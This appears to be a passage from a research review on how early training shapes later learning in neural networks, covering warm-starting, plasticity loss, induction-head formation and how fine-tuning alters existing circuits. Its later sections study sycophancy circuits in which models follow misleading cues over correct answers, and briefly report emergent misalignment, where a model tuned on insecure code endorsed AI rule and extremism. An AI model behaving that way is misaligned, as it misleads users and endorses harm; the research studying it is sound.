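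Early training can make a network less accurate on new data, even when the early data are a representative sample of the later data. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained a classifier on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, then continued from the learned weights on all of them, a method called warm-starting. They trained a second classifier on all the images from the beginning, starting from random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started classifier classified 74.4 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 78.0 per cent for the second. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, the scores were 35.0 and 41.4 per cent.

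A few epochs of training on half the data were enough to make the network generalise worse. Logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss surface has a single valley, was hardly affected. That is to be expected if the problem comes from where training starts on a surface with many valleys. Ash and Adams also found that the new images produced much larger gradients than the ones the network had already fitted. The warm-started network was therefore learning mostly from the new half of the data, which may partly explain why it generalised worse.

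Different conditions may explain why these results seem to conflict with the success of pretraining. Ash and Adams studied tasks with plenty of labelled data, from which a newly initialized network can learn what it needs. They also didn't vary the image crops or change the step size during training, though both are common in practice. The gap could be larger or smaller in a well-tuned system.

### Does longer pretraining make a model harder to change?

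Warm-starting involves a single change of data, but some systems have to learn one task after another. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), networks trained on a sequence of thousands of tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They became much worse at learning new tasks, a problem called loss of plasticity. The paper also cites reinforcement-learning experiments in which early learning harmed later learning, which that field calls primacy bias.

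Plasticity loss may be a separate problem from critical periods. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks keep their plasticity, but critical periods can still occur in these networks. A network might therefore have lasting damage from an early stage of training and still keep learning new tasks.

Pretraining is a very long early stage of a language model's training. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) used the word "ossification" for the possibility that pretraining can harm a model's performance on a later task. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), however, more pretraining steadily lowered the loss after fine-tuning on every dataset except the genome of a house cat, which presumably has little in common with the pretraining text.

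*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that longer pretraining made several models, of different sizes and architectures, less adaptable, an effect it calls catastrophic overtraining. Its theoretical analysis implies that the effect is worst when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks are poorly matched, and that regularising the fine-tuning may not prevent it. How much the optimiser, the data and the pretraining objective contribute is still unknown.

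Both results could be right. Pretraining gives a model useful features, but it may also make the model more sensitive to weight changes. More pretraining could then improve fine-tuned performance for a long time before the growing sensitivity outweighed the better features. In that case, the best time to stop pretraining would depend on what the developer wanted to teach the model next, and a model that predicted text better could still be a worse starting point for fine-tuning.

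### What remains of a forgotten language

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used speech models to imitate children who are adopted abroad and forget their first language. They trained speech recognisers with 109 million weights on English, French or German, usually for 8,400 updates, and then only on another of these languages. When a model switched from German to French, its accuracy on German fell to 25.9 per cent within 4,000 updates, close to the 25.4 per cent it would have scored on shuffled audio, which carries no useful information. The model's final accuracy on French was 93.6 per cent, against 93.7 per cent for a model trained on French alone for the same total number of updates.

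By these measures, the German stage had left no trace. But when the researchers trained the model on German again, it reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than a model that had learned only French. It also needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than a model that had switched from English to French, so the advantage didn't come just from having learned two languages.

The traces were mainly in the lowest four of the 12 layers that process the audio. Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between the German-first and French-only models, and the relearning advantage shrank most when they swapped the lowest ones. They also compared how the models organised a fixed set of German recordings, and found that the German-first model's remaining similarity to a German model stopped declining after about 15,000 updates on French.

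The network may not have completely forgotten German. The researchers tested German after the switch by connecting the changing audio layers to the original German text decoder. Accuracy would fall if those layers began to represent speech in a form the old decoder couldn't use, even if they still held information about German. The faster relearning suggests that at least some of that information survived.

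Plantinga and colleagues argue that low-level features last because the higher layers are built on them, so changing them would disrupt everything above. This argument would explain why the image classifiers recovered from upside-down photographs and swapped labels but not from prolonged blur, which removes the small-scale patterns that low layers detect. It doesn't explain warm-starting, where the early images contain the same small-scale patterns as the later ones but the network still performs worse.

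Another speech study found no critical period. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained HuBERT, a model that learns from recordings without transcripts, on Japanese or French for between 5,000 and 120,000 steps, then on English for 120,000 steps. They tested whether it could tell apart English sounds such as those in "dig" and "dog". Models that started English later did about as well or better, whereas people who start a language later tend to do worse. When English came first, models trained on it for longer tended to lose more of this ability later, whereas people tend to lose less of a first language the longer they have been exposed to it.

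There was no evidence of a critical period, but earlier training still had an effect. Every model that began with another language did worse on English than a model that had trained only on English for the same 120,000 steps. The deficit was largest after a short first stage.

The result is harder to interpret because HuBERT learns to predict labels that an earlier model generates. In this experiment, the English labels came from the checkpoint that had learned the first language. Longer training on that language may have improved both the labels and the starting weights, and better labels could have hidden some of the harm from a later start on English. Plantinga and colleagues trained their models on human transcripts, which didn't depend on what the model had learned first.

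### Resets, different data and longer training

Ash and Adams found a simple remedy for warm-starting, which they called shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, they multiplied every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and added a little random noise:

θ ← λθ + noise

In a simple ReLU network without bias terms, shrinking the weights makes predictions less confident but leaves the predicted class of every image unchanged. The network keeps much of what it has learned, and the gradients from old and new images become closer in size. In the main experiments, this closed the gap in accuracy, and the network still fit the data faster than a fresh one. In *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022), the weights keep 40 per cent of their previous values, and the noise added to them is a new set of initial weights multiplied by 0.1.

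Larger steps or smaller batches could also close the gap, but then training took about as long as starting from scratch. Those networks' final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had apparently recovered by forgetting the first stage. Shrink and perturb is more useful because it doesn't require the network to forget everything it has learned.

For long sequences of tasks, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* proposes continual backpropagation, which repeatedly resets selected parts of the network while the rest keeps learning. This method prevented plasticity loss in the paper's supervised experiments and in a preliminary reinforcement-learning test. The weights to reset throughout training may differ from those to target when repairing a network that has already stopped learning.

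*The Kinetics of Training*, a single-author preprint, took a small Pythia language model that hadn't yet formed induction heads and trained it on plain text for varying lengths of time. It then added passages with repeated tokens, from which the model could learn the induction circuit. Without any delay, the circuit took about 506 steps to form. After 600 or 1,200 steps of plain text, it took about 1,110. After 3,600 steps, it still hadn't formed 4,400 steps after the passages were added. The validation loss fell smoothly throughout the delay, so it gave no sign that the model was becoming less able to learn the circuit.

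An attention head's query and key weights determine which earlier positions it takes information from, and its value and output weights determine what it passes on. During the delay, the heads' attention became more narrowly focused. Reinitialising only the query and key weights restored learning in all six runs. Reinitialising only the value and output weights restored it in none, the same result as with no reset. Resetting all the attention weights worked no better than resetting the query and key weights alone. If this result holds up, a model could stop learning a new circuit because its heads' attention has become fixed on particular positions, even though it still has enough weights to represent the circuit.

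The evidence is still thin, since most conditions had between two and six runs and training used far fewer tokens than ordinary pretraining. Larger models also remained able to learn for longer. The limit was about 3,200 steps of plain text for the model with 70 million weights, but more than 8,000 for one with 410 million. The author attributes the failure to a shortage of uncommitted heads, but models that had failed when repeated passages made up half of each batch learned the circuit without resets when the share rose to about 71 per cent or more.

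In several of these experiments, longer training on the same data did little to undo the effects of early learning, but those effects are not necessarily permanent. In Sager and colleagues' addition networks, concentrated circuits stayed concentrated for 200,000 epochs under standard training. Equalising the learning signal across neurons then spread the circuits over almost the whole layer within 300 epochs, while accuracy stayed above 98 per cent. How long an early structure lasts can therefore depend more on whether later training counteracts it than on the number of training steps.

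## Do new circuits grow out of old ones during pretraining?

An early circuit has the most influence on later learning if training reuses its parts for new functions. Evolution often works this way. In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word exaptation for a trait that takes on a use natural selection did not originally shape it for. Feathers are the usual example, since they probably kept animals warm before they were used for flight. In neuroscience, Michael Anderson argued in 2010 that brains often put existing circuits to new uses, which he called neural reuse.

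Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, used an evolutionary algorithm to tune a very small network controlling a simulated agent, until the agent could both balance a pole and catch falling circles while avoiding falling lines. Either task alone required at least two neurons in the network's middle layer, and the best agent managed both with only two, so both neurons must have served both tasks. But networks that had evolved for one task did hardly better than random ones on the other. The best agent had spent 500 generations on pole-balancing before it faced both tasks, but agents that faced both from the start gave similar results. So even when two functions use all the same neurons, that doesn't show that one grew out of the other.

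Like evolution, gradient descent modifies what is already there and can't plan ahead. It can therefore usually adapt a part that already does most of what a new function needs faster than one that does nothing useful. But evolution tries out variants in a population, whereas gradient descent adjusts all the weights of a single network at once. A species that moves to a new environment may no longer need what a trait used to do, but in pretraining the kinds of text that shaped an old function keep appearing, so damaging it raises the loss. Researchers also have an advantage over biologists because they can train the network again without the early circuit.

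### Three tests of reuse

Evidence that a new function reuses an old circuit can come from three tests, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Overlap: the same parts are active in both functions.
2. Ablation: removing those parts harms the new function as well as the old one.
3. Prevention: keeping the earlier circuit from forming delays or blocks the later function.

Overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that one grew out of the other, because some parts of a network are active on almost every input. Ablation shows that the finished network depends on the shared parts, but the two circuits could have developed together. Ablation can also miss a real connection if an early circuit helped a later one form and then disappeared.

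Preventing the earlier circuit from forming is a direct test of whether the later one grows out of it. But disabling parts of a network throughout training also reduces its capacity, which might by itself make the network learn the later function more slowly. Disabling an equal number of unrelated parts in another run would show how much of the delay comes from lost capacity.

### How an induction circuit forms

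Induction heads are the standard case of a circuit that needs an earlier part. The circuit links, finds and copies tokens in the same way as the lookup circuit that Chen and colleagues studied, and it divides these steps between two kinds of attention head. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C A B, so that the next token should be C:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The position of C now carries the information that B came just before it.
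2. At the second B, an induction head in a later layer searches for a position that carries this information, and finds C.
3. The induction head copies C to the output.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a small two-layer model. In attention-only models, ablation shows that in-context learning (using information in the prompt without changing the weights) depends on induction heads. These heads appear abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improves sharply.

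The induction head therefore depends on the previous-token head, but this is exaptation only if the previous-token head was already useful for something else. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) presume in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that neither head reduces the loss on its own. In ordinary text, however, knowing the previous word helps predict the next one, and in Chen and colleagues' language model, the linking step became usable well before the finding step. So a previous-token head could form for a simpler purpose and later become part of the induction circuit.

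To study how the circuit forms, Singh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a matching task. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then a third character of the same kind as one of the first two. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network had to find the correct one in the sequence itself. Accuracy stalled at about 50 per cent while the network could narrow its answer to the two labels shown but not pick the correct one. Accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99 per cent as the induction heads formed.

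All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other made almost no difference. But the strongest head could reach 98 per cent accuracy alone, and so could the other seven together. Someone who ablated the heads one at a time might have concluded that most of them didn't contribute.

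Singh and colleagues also trained the network with only one second-layer head switched on from the start. Every head learned the task by itself, though more slowly than the full network, so having several heads speeds up learning but isn't necessary. The head that formed second in the full network was the third slowest on its own, and they suggest that the strongest head may have helped it form sooner. They also found three previous-token heads in the first layer, each able to support at least one of the strongest induction heads. Blocking just one previous-token head would therefore probably not stop the circuit from forming.

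In other experiments, they held some activations at chosen values throughout training to study how the remaining parts developed. They identified three smaller circuits that develop gradually and whose interaction may cause the sudden improvement. One copies the chosen label to the output, a step that earlier researchers had often assumed was easy. If these circuits depend on one another like the weights in the two-weight network, the loss would stay nearly flat until all three had partly developed, and then fall quickly.

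### Competing strategies that share parts

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) used a similar game, but each kind of character kept the same label throughout training. The network could still find the label in the sequence, or memorize which label belonged to which character. It first relied on in-context learning, then switched to a hybrid strategy in which it memorized the right label but could output it only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence.

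The researchers swapped the two labels in a sequence to find out which strategy a network was using. In-context learning produces the swapped label, whereas the hybrid strategy produces the one from training. In-context learning dominated at first. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and then the hybrid became dominant.

The induction heads in the second layer survived and became part of the hybrid strategy, although from the network's behaviour alone one circuit seemed to have replaced another. The change came from the first-layer heads, which stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. When the researchers gave earlier checkpoints the second layer from the end of training, their behaviour hardly changed, except at the very beginning of training. When they froze the first layer partway through, the balance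 between the strategies stayed where it was.

The ablation test also indicates that the hybrid strategy relies on the shared parts. On a task designed to measure this strategy, the finished network was 98.7 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell to 57.5 per cent when the researchers removed the first layer's influence on the second-layer heads' keys, and to 59.3 per cent when they removed its influence on those heads' values. Yet a one-layer network can also learn the hybrid strategy. The two-layer network may use both layers for it because it developed the strategy alongside in-context learning, which needs both, but it might have used both anyway.

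In-context learning, which dominated first, also depended partly on the hybrid strategy that dominated later. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning could form quickly only while the hybrid was slowly developing, and could not form once the hybrid was complete. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

In the original game, the matching characters were usually different drawings of the same character. When the researchers used the same drawing for both, the hybrid lost its long-term advantage and in-context learning persisted. Whether an early strategy survives can therefore depend on which strategy the training data favour in the long run. These networks were tiny and learned only one task, so the result shows that strategies can share parts and compete, but not how often they do so in language models.

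### Copying before suppression

Similar changes occur in models trained on ordinary text. Dahiya and Blondin (*Copying Before Suppression*, 2026) followed Pythia language models as they learned to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears once. Early in training, the models gave the repeated name a higher probability than the correct one in most sentences. At step 2,000, the model with 160 million weights gave the correct name the higher probability only 32 per cent of the time, although its general text prediction was improving steadily. Its accuracy recovered soon afterwards.

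Part of the cause was a set of attention heads that copied the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output with its average output over sentences where no name was repeated. This made the correct name more likely relative to the repeated one in all four models they tested. They then changed only what the heads received from the first mention of the repeated name, making it represent a different name. The heads' support shifted to that name, which shows that they copied the name itself.

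In the finished 160-million-weight model, the head that contributes most to the correct choice lowers the score of the repeated name. At step 2,000, it gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to the second mention of that name, but by step 3,000 it gave 85 per cent. Copying the head's final weights into the early model raised accuracy from 32 to 69 per cent. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 still left the model below chance, so the early head was not just a weak version of the final one.

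Some of the information that harmed the early model later became useful. At step 2,000, replacing the model's internal state at the second mention of the repeated name with random values raised the correct name's score relative to the repeated name's by 0.92. In the finished model, the same intervention lowered it by 4.13. At the other positions Dahiya and Blondin tested in the sentence, the intervention's effect had the same sign early and late in training.

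They also tested whether the mature suppressing head depends on an early part of the network. They replaced the output of the first feed-forward block, which processes each token before the later layers, with its output for a similar sentence without a repeated name. In all three model sizes, the suppressing head then paid less attention to the repeated name:

| Weights in the model | Lowest accuracy early in training | Suppressing head's attention to the repeated name | The same after replacing the first block's output |
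|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 32% | 93% | 68% |
| 410 million | 29% | 34% | 16% |
| 1 billion | 36% | 53% | 28% |

Almost none of this effect passed directly from the first block to the suppressing head, so other parts must carry the information between them. The same intervention on the early models raised the correct name's score relative to the repeated name's. The early error and the later suppression therefore share a source, but this doesn't show that copying had to develop before suppression could.

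Suppression could have grown out of copying, because copying strengthens the training signal for suppression. The slope of the loss with respect to a wrong word's score equals the probability the network gives that word. When copying raises the probability of a wrong name, it therefore also increases the gradient that lowers that probability. The early 160-million-weight model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4 per cent, twice that of the correct name. However, the training text might cause copying to develop before suppression for other reasons. Dahiya and Blondin say that distinguishing the explanations would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression, which would be a prevention test.

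The order is quite regular. Nine other runs of the 160-million-weight model, with different seeds, data orders or initial weights, all went through the same period of below-chance accuracy. In two separately trained GPT-2 models, sensitivity to the repetition was also harmful before suppression developed, although a different head did the suppressing in each. But this regularity doesn't show whether the earlier development helps the later one, and the same is true of the order in which models learn simple and combined skills.

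### What measures of overlap can show

The word "reuse" sometimes refers to something else. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how far a model relies on the same parts for different examples of one task. For each example, they estimated which attention heads and feed-forward blocks mattered most, and called a fixed fraction of them that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least a chosen share of these individual circuits. Their score is

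Reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where Cᵢ is the circuit for example i and S is the task's circuit. OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, has 272 such parts, so the top 10 per cent for each example is about 27. If 15 of an example's 27 parts appear in at least 95 per cent of the circuits for that task, the example scores 56 per cent.

Li and Subramani calculated this score at ten points in OLMo-2-1B's training, on tasks including addition, multiple-choice science questions and the two-name task. With the 95 per cent threshold, the score was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 per cent depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main stage, which ended at about 4 trillion tokens, the score was 19 to 26 per cent on the two-name task and at most 19 per cent on the others.

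The score compares examples of one task at one checkpoint. It doesn't compare different functions or follow particular parts through training, so its decline doesn't show that the model stopped building new functions from old circuits. If the same 27 parts handled every addition problem and did nothing else, the score would be 100 per cent with no reuse between functions. The score would be low if a model took over parts from many older functions but used different ones for different additions.

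High scores early in training are also hard to interpret. The model was still close to guessing on most of the tasks, so the parts that recurred across examples may have been processing text in general. The results for the two-name task are clearer. From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, when larger circuits containing 30 per cent of the parts were used, ablating the task's circuit did much more harm than ablating a random set of the same size.

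Li and Subramani also compared the circuits for different tasks in five fully trained models. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, 14 of the 17 parts shared by all six tasks were feed-forward blocks, which may do general work that every task requires. Earlier researchers had found that 78 per cent of the attention heads in one task's circuit in GPT-2 Medium were also in another's. Such overlap could come from a common algorithm or from parts that the model needs for almost everything.

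The result depends on what counts as a part. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons instead, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's. The circuits also depended on how the researchers estimated importance. For the same task, circuits from two methods shared only 23 per cent of their combined parts, while circuits from one of these methods for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. A change in overlap between checkpoints would therefore be more convincing if it appeared with both methods.

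Skills that develop together may also share mechanisms. Liu and colleagues averaged each model's internal activity on prompts that it answered correctly, giving one pattern for each task. They then used the learning curves of tasks with similar patterns to predict how quickly a combined skill would develop. Depending on the model, the predictions accounted for an average of 68 to 84 per cent of the variation in the combined skills' learning curves. Shared mechanisms could explain this, but so could similar difficulty. The researchers didn't intervene on the mechanisms during training, so they couldn't separate the two explanations.

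In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used timing and ablation to study how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Performance changed markedly around steps 1,000 and 2,000, and in two of the models, some heads' attention to the clarifying word rose along with performance. Ablating these heads made the models worse at telling the meanings apart, especially the smallest, which has 14 million weights.

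The clarifying word always came just before the ambiguous one, so a head that attended to any previous token would also seem relevant. Rivière and Trott therefore inserted words between the two, as in "tense kind of atmosphere". The heads in the smallest model were sensitive to such changes, while several in the 410-million-weight model attended to the clarifying word more reliably. The smallest model's ability to interpret ambiguous words may rely partly on a general tendency to attend to nearby words. Researchers would still need to disrupt that tendency during training to establish that it came first and helped the ability form.

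### Parts that last and roles that last

A circuit's parts can remain while their function changes, as when the induction heads in Singh and colleagues' 2025 experiment became part of the hybrid strategy. Other parts can also take over a circuit's function. Dahiya and Blondin cite a study by Tigges and colleagues, who found that broad algorithms can stay stable during training even when the attention heads that carry them out change.

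The copying heads show how hard it can be to say whether a circuit has survived. In the original 160-million-weight model, the set of heads that reduced accuracy at step 2,000 persisted but eventually became useful for the same task. A researcher who found these heads early and assumed they would always be harmful might remove heads that the finished model needed.

The final stage of pretraining can also change which parts of a model matter for a task. In OLMo-2-1B, Li and Subramani ablated the parts common to nearly all examples of the two-name task and scored their importance on a scale where zero means no more important than random parts. The score was 50 to 70 per cent throughout most of the main stage, but between 9 and 13 per cent after a further 51 billion tokens of selected data with a falling step size. They identified the common parts afresh at each checkpoint, so this doesn't show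 that the old circuit vanished. The model may have come to use more parts, or different parts for different sentences.

Hebbar and Hubinger treated the survival of early circuits as one sign of high path dependence. These cases suggest measuring survival both by following the same heads over time, to see whether they last, and by testing their effect at each checkpoint, to see whether their role changes. A safety check halfway through training needs both measurements, because the heads it identified might still be there at the end but serve a different strategy, or the behaviour might continue through heads that nobody had examined.

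## What fine-tuning does to the circuits already there

Reuse is easier to study in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because researchers can keep the starting network, take it apart and compare it with the tuned one. When fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, it may have done any of four things to the circuit behind that behaviour:

| Outcome | The old circuit afterwards | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
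| Strengthening | Does the same job better or more often | The same parts carry the behaviour before and after |
| Wrapping | Works as before, but a small addition alters its output | Deleting the addition brings back the old output |
| Routing around | Stays intact, but its usual inputs no longer activate it | Activating it directly brings back the old behaviour |
| Building | Is joined or replaced by parts that did nothing for the task before | Removing the new parts now harms the task |

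A single training run can do several of these at once.

### Strengthening, wrapping and routing around

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave models short texts describing the contents of seven boxes, such as "The key is in Box M, the coin is in Box T...", followed by "Box M contains the". In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that completes the sentence. Some heads gather information at the first mention of Box M, others pass it to the second mention and then to the end of the text, and a final group uses that information to attend to "key". The information is mainly the position of the right box in the text, rather than its name or contents.

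Prakash and colleagues then tested three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Other developers had made Vicuna-7B and Goat-7B, and the team trained FLoat-7B on the same data as Goat-7B. In each model, they replaced the output of every attention head outside the 72 with that head's average output.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
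| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 1 per cent or less. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly enhanced the existing mechanism, since the original heads recover at least 88 per cent of each tuned model's accuracy. But Llama-7B already scored 66 per cent before fine-tuning. Arithmetic training added 16 percentage points, and the original heads account for only 6 or 7 of them. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, roughly the original circuit plus about a hundred more. They had earlier dropped heads that contributed less than 1 per cent, so some of the additional heads may already have made small contributions in Llama-7B.

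To study wrapping, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used small models whose abilities they knew exactly. They compiled some transformers directly from short programs and trained others on strings from artificial grammars. In one experiment, the starting model could count one letter in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count another. Suppose every fine-tuning string has three more b's than a's. A model that can count a's doesn't have to learn to count b's, because it can add 3 to its old answer. If f is the old ability and g the added step, the tuned model computes

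g(f(x))

Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper. Wrappers were often confined to a few weights or neurons, and pruning these made the old ability reappear. In the counting example, the tuned model would also fail on any string without exactly three more b's than a's. The study covers fine-tuning with step sizes often 10 to 1,000 times smaller than in pretraining. Larger steps might change the underlying ability more.

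*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), the early study of routing around, examines DPO and toxic language. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) summarizes it as showing that DPO bypasses an ability from pretraining and leaves it in place. To see how this could work, suppose a ReLU neuron makes insults more likely whenever its input is positive, and a hostile prompt gives it an input of 2. Training could weaken the neuron's effect on the output, or it could make the earlier layers subtract 3, so that the input becomes −1 and the neuron stays off. In the second case, the neuron is unchanged, and any later update that adds the 3 back would make insults more likely again.

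### Four biases that share a circuit

Gupta and colleagues followed one unwanted behaviour through several stages of training. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, and a common explanation for it is that human raters reward agreement. To test whether post-training creates the mechanism, they used multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, meaning added text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. There were four main kinds of cue:

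- a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is B";
- a fake earlier answer that the prompt attributes to the model;
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option;
- an example earlier in the prompt that gives the same question a wrong answer.

The researchers collected questions that a model answered correctly without the cue but answered with the cued option when the cue was present. They patched each attention head in turn, replacing its output at the end of the cued prompt with its output on the same question without the cue, and counted how many answers changed back. Patching the eight most effective heads together reversed 92 per cent of the changed answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 85 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, across the four kinds of cue. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 per cent. The Llama figure may be slightly high, because the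 researchers had also used a fifth of its test cases to select the heads.

The same heads responded to different kinds of cue. In the two models where the researchers selected heads using three kinds of cue and tested them on the fourth, the heads still undid 60 to 98 per cent of the changes. The circuit was less compact in Qwen-2.5-14B, where eight heads undid 44 per cent. Removing a single head made almost no difference in four of the five models tested this way, which again shows that ablating parts one at a time can hide what they do together.

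### Did assistant training build the circuit?

If post-training had written the bias into these heads, restoring their old weights should reduce it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for six of the heads into a tuned version of Llama, the Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint. On a fixed set of questions, the tuned model chose the cued wrong option 80 per cent of the time before the copy and 81 to 82 per cent after it. In Gemma-2-2b, the rate fell only from 100 per cent to between 95 and 99. Copying weights elsewhere in the network did change the rate, which rose from 21 to 90 per cent in the base model when it was given the tuned model's first 12 layers.

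The researchers copied only some of the weights, and the copied heads still received their inputs from the tuned model's other layers. The experiment therefore shows that these weights don't account for the difference between the base and tuned models, but post-training may still have changed other parts of the mechanism.

Comparisons between base and tuned models can be misleading because they usually use chat format, in which special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Base models have mostly not learned to answer in that format. Researchers tested both versions of Llama-3.1-8B on questions that both answered correctly without a cue. In chat format, the base model never followed the cue, and the tuned model followed it 48 per cent of the time. In plain text, which both can process, the rates were 75 per cent for the base model and 58 per cent for the tuned model. Post-training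 significantly reduced the bias in four of the six models tested in plain text. It increased the bias in OLMo-2-7B, but the increase was no longer significant when the researchers scored the models' written answers instead of their probabilities for each option letter.

Very little training was needed to make the bias appear in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model for 50 steps on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading cue. Across three random selections of examples, the tuned models chose the cued option 86 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the Tulu model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Patching the eight heads from Meta's own tuned Llama undid 54 to 73 per cent of the changed answers, compared with at most 3 per cent for random heads. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of code produced rates of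 81 to 91 per cent.

These rates count every question with a cue, including ones the model couldn't answer even without the cue, and on questions without cues the briefly tuned models were less accurate than the Tulu model. Before tuning, the base model had answered only about 3 per cent of the questions correctly in chat format. The 200 examples may therefore have taught it mainly to answer questions in that format, and its existing response to cues appeared along with that ability. This would still matter for safety, because a developer who removed every flattering answer from the fine-tuning data would not have removed the source of the bias.

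The model can enter this state without further training. Gupta and colleagues put eight ordinary exchanges before each question. When these used chat markers, the Llama base model gave the cued answer on 19 of 41 questions that it could otherwise answer, compared with none when the same text had no chat markers. Adding a fixed vector to the activations in one layer of the base model also raised its rate of cued answers from 18 to 87 per cent on a fixed set of questions, while a random vector had no effect.

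### What the last stage of training changed

The final training stage of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 is reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option before and after this stage. The effect grew by about 1 to 12 percentage points in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of these increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was the 70-billion-weight model, but its final stage changed the weights 45 times less than the 8-billion-weight model's did, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning at that size.

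Two developers can start from the same base model, inherit the same circuit, and end up with models that differ considerably in how much they use it. Meta and the Tulu team both started from Llama-3.1-8B, but the bias was weaker in Meta's finished model, where a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 15 percentage points less than in the Tulu team's.

To find out where the final stage acted, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the checkpoints before and after it. A head's attention pattern records how much it takes from each earlier position. They ran one checkpoint on a question, but in six middle layers they used the patterns that the other checkpoint produced on the same question. If S is the average effect of a cue, the share of the change that the swap transfers is

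M = (S with swapped attention − S before the final stage) / (S after the final stage − S before it)

For example, if the effect was 20 percentage points before the final stage and 26 after, a swap that raised it from 20 to 24 would give M = 0.67. On questions where the user suggests an answer, M was 0.72 to 0.73 in Tulu-3-8B and 0.61 to 0.62 in OLMo-2-7B, whichever checkpoint received the other's patterns. These tests used only 57 and 54 questions.

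Gupta and colleagues set pass marks for many of their tests in advance, and they report that the results missed 13 of them. One required the six middle layers to transfer more than twice as much as any control set of layers. Tulu failed this test because two random sets transferred 63 and 74 per cent of the change. Both sets happened to include layer 17, which contains an important head from the shared circuit. For each model, the researchers then drew 20 new random sets that excluded the circuit's layers, and all of them transferred less than 30 per cent. They thought of separating layer 17 only after seeing the first result, and they tested the idea on the same questions.

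Reinforcement learning seems to act largely through earlier layers and through circuit heads other than those that attend mostly to the letter of the cued option. If it strengthened the bias mainly by increasing those heads' attention to the cue, changing that attention should have transferred most of the difference, but it transferred only about 36 per cent in OLMo and none in Tulu.

The circuit also matters much less outside multiple choice. When a user stated a wrong belief before an open trivia question, patching the heads restored 15.6 per cent of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2b, compared with 1.3 to 7.1 per cent for random heads. In Llama it restored 7.1 per cent, barely more than the best random set. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their heads may overlap with those other researchers have found to select the letter in multiple-choice questions. This could explain why such different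 cues share a circuit, because any cue that changes the letter would have to act through the heads that select it. Sycophancy in ordinary conversation may depend mostly on other parts of the model.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is a more alarming example of a small update with wide effects. Askin and colleagues review the evidence that fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. A model fine-tuned only on writing insecure code went on to endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. Other researchers produced similar effects by fine-tuning models of several families and sizes on bad medical or financial advice.

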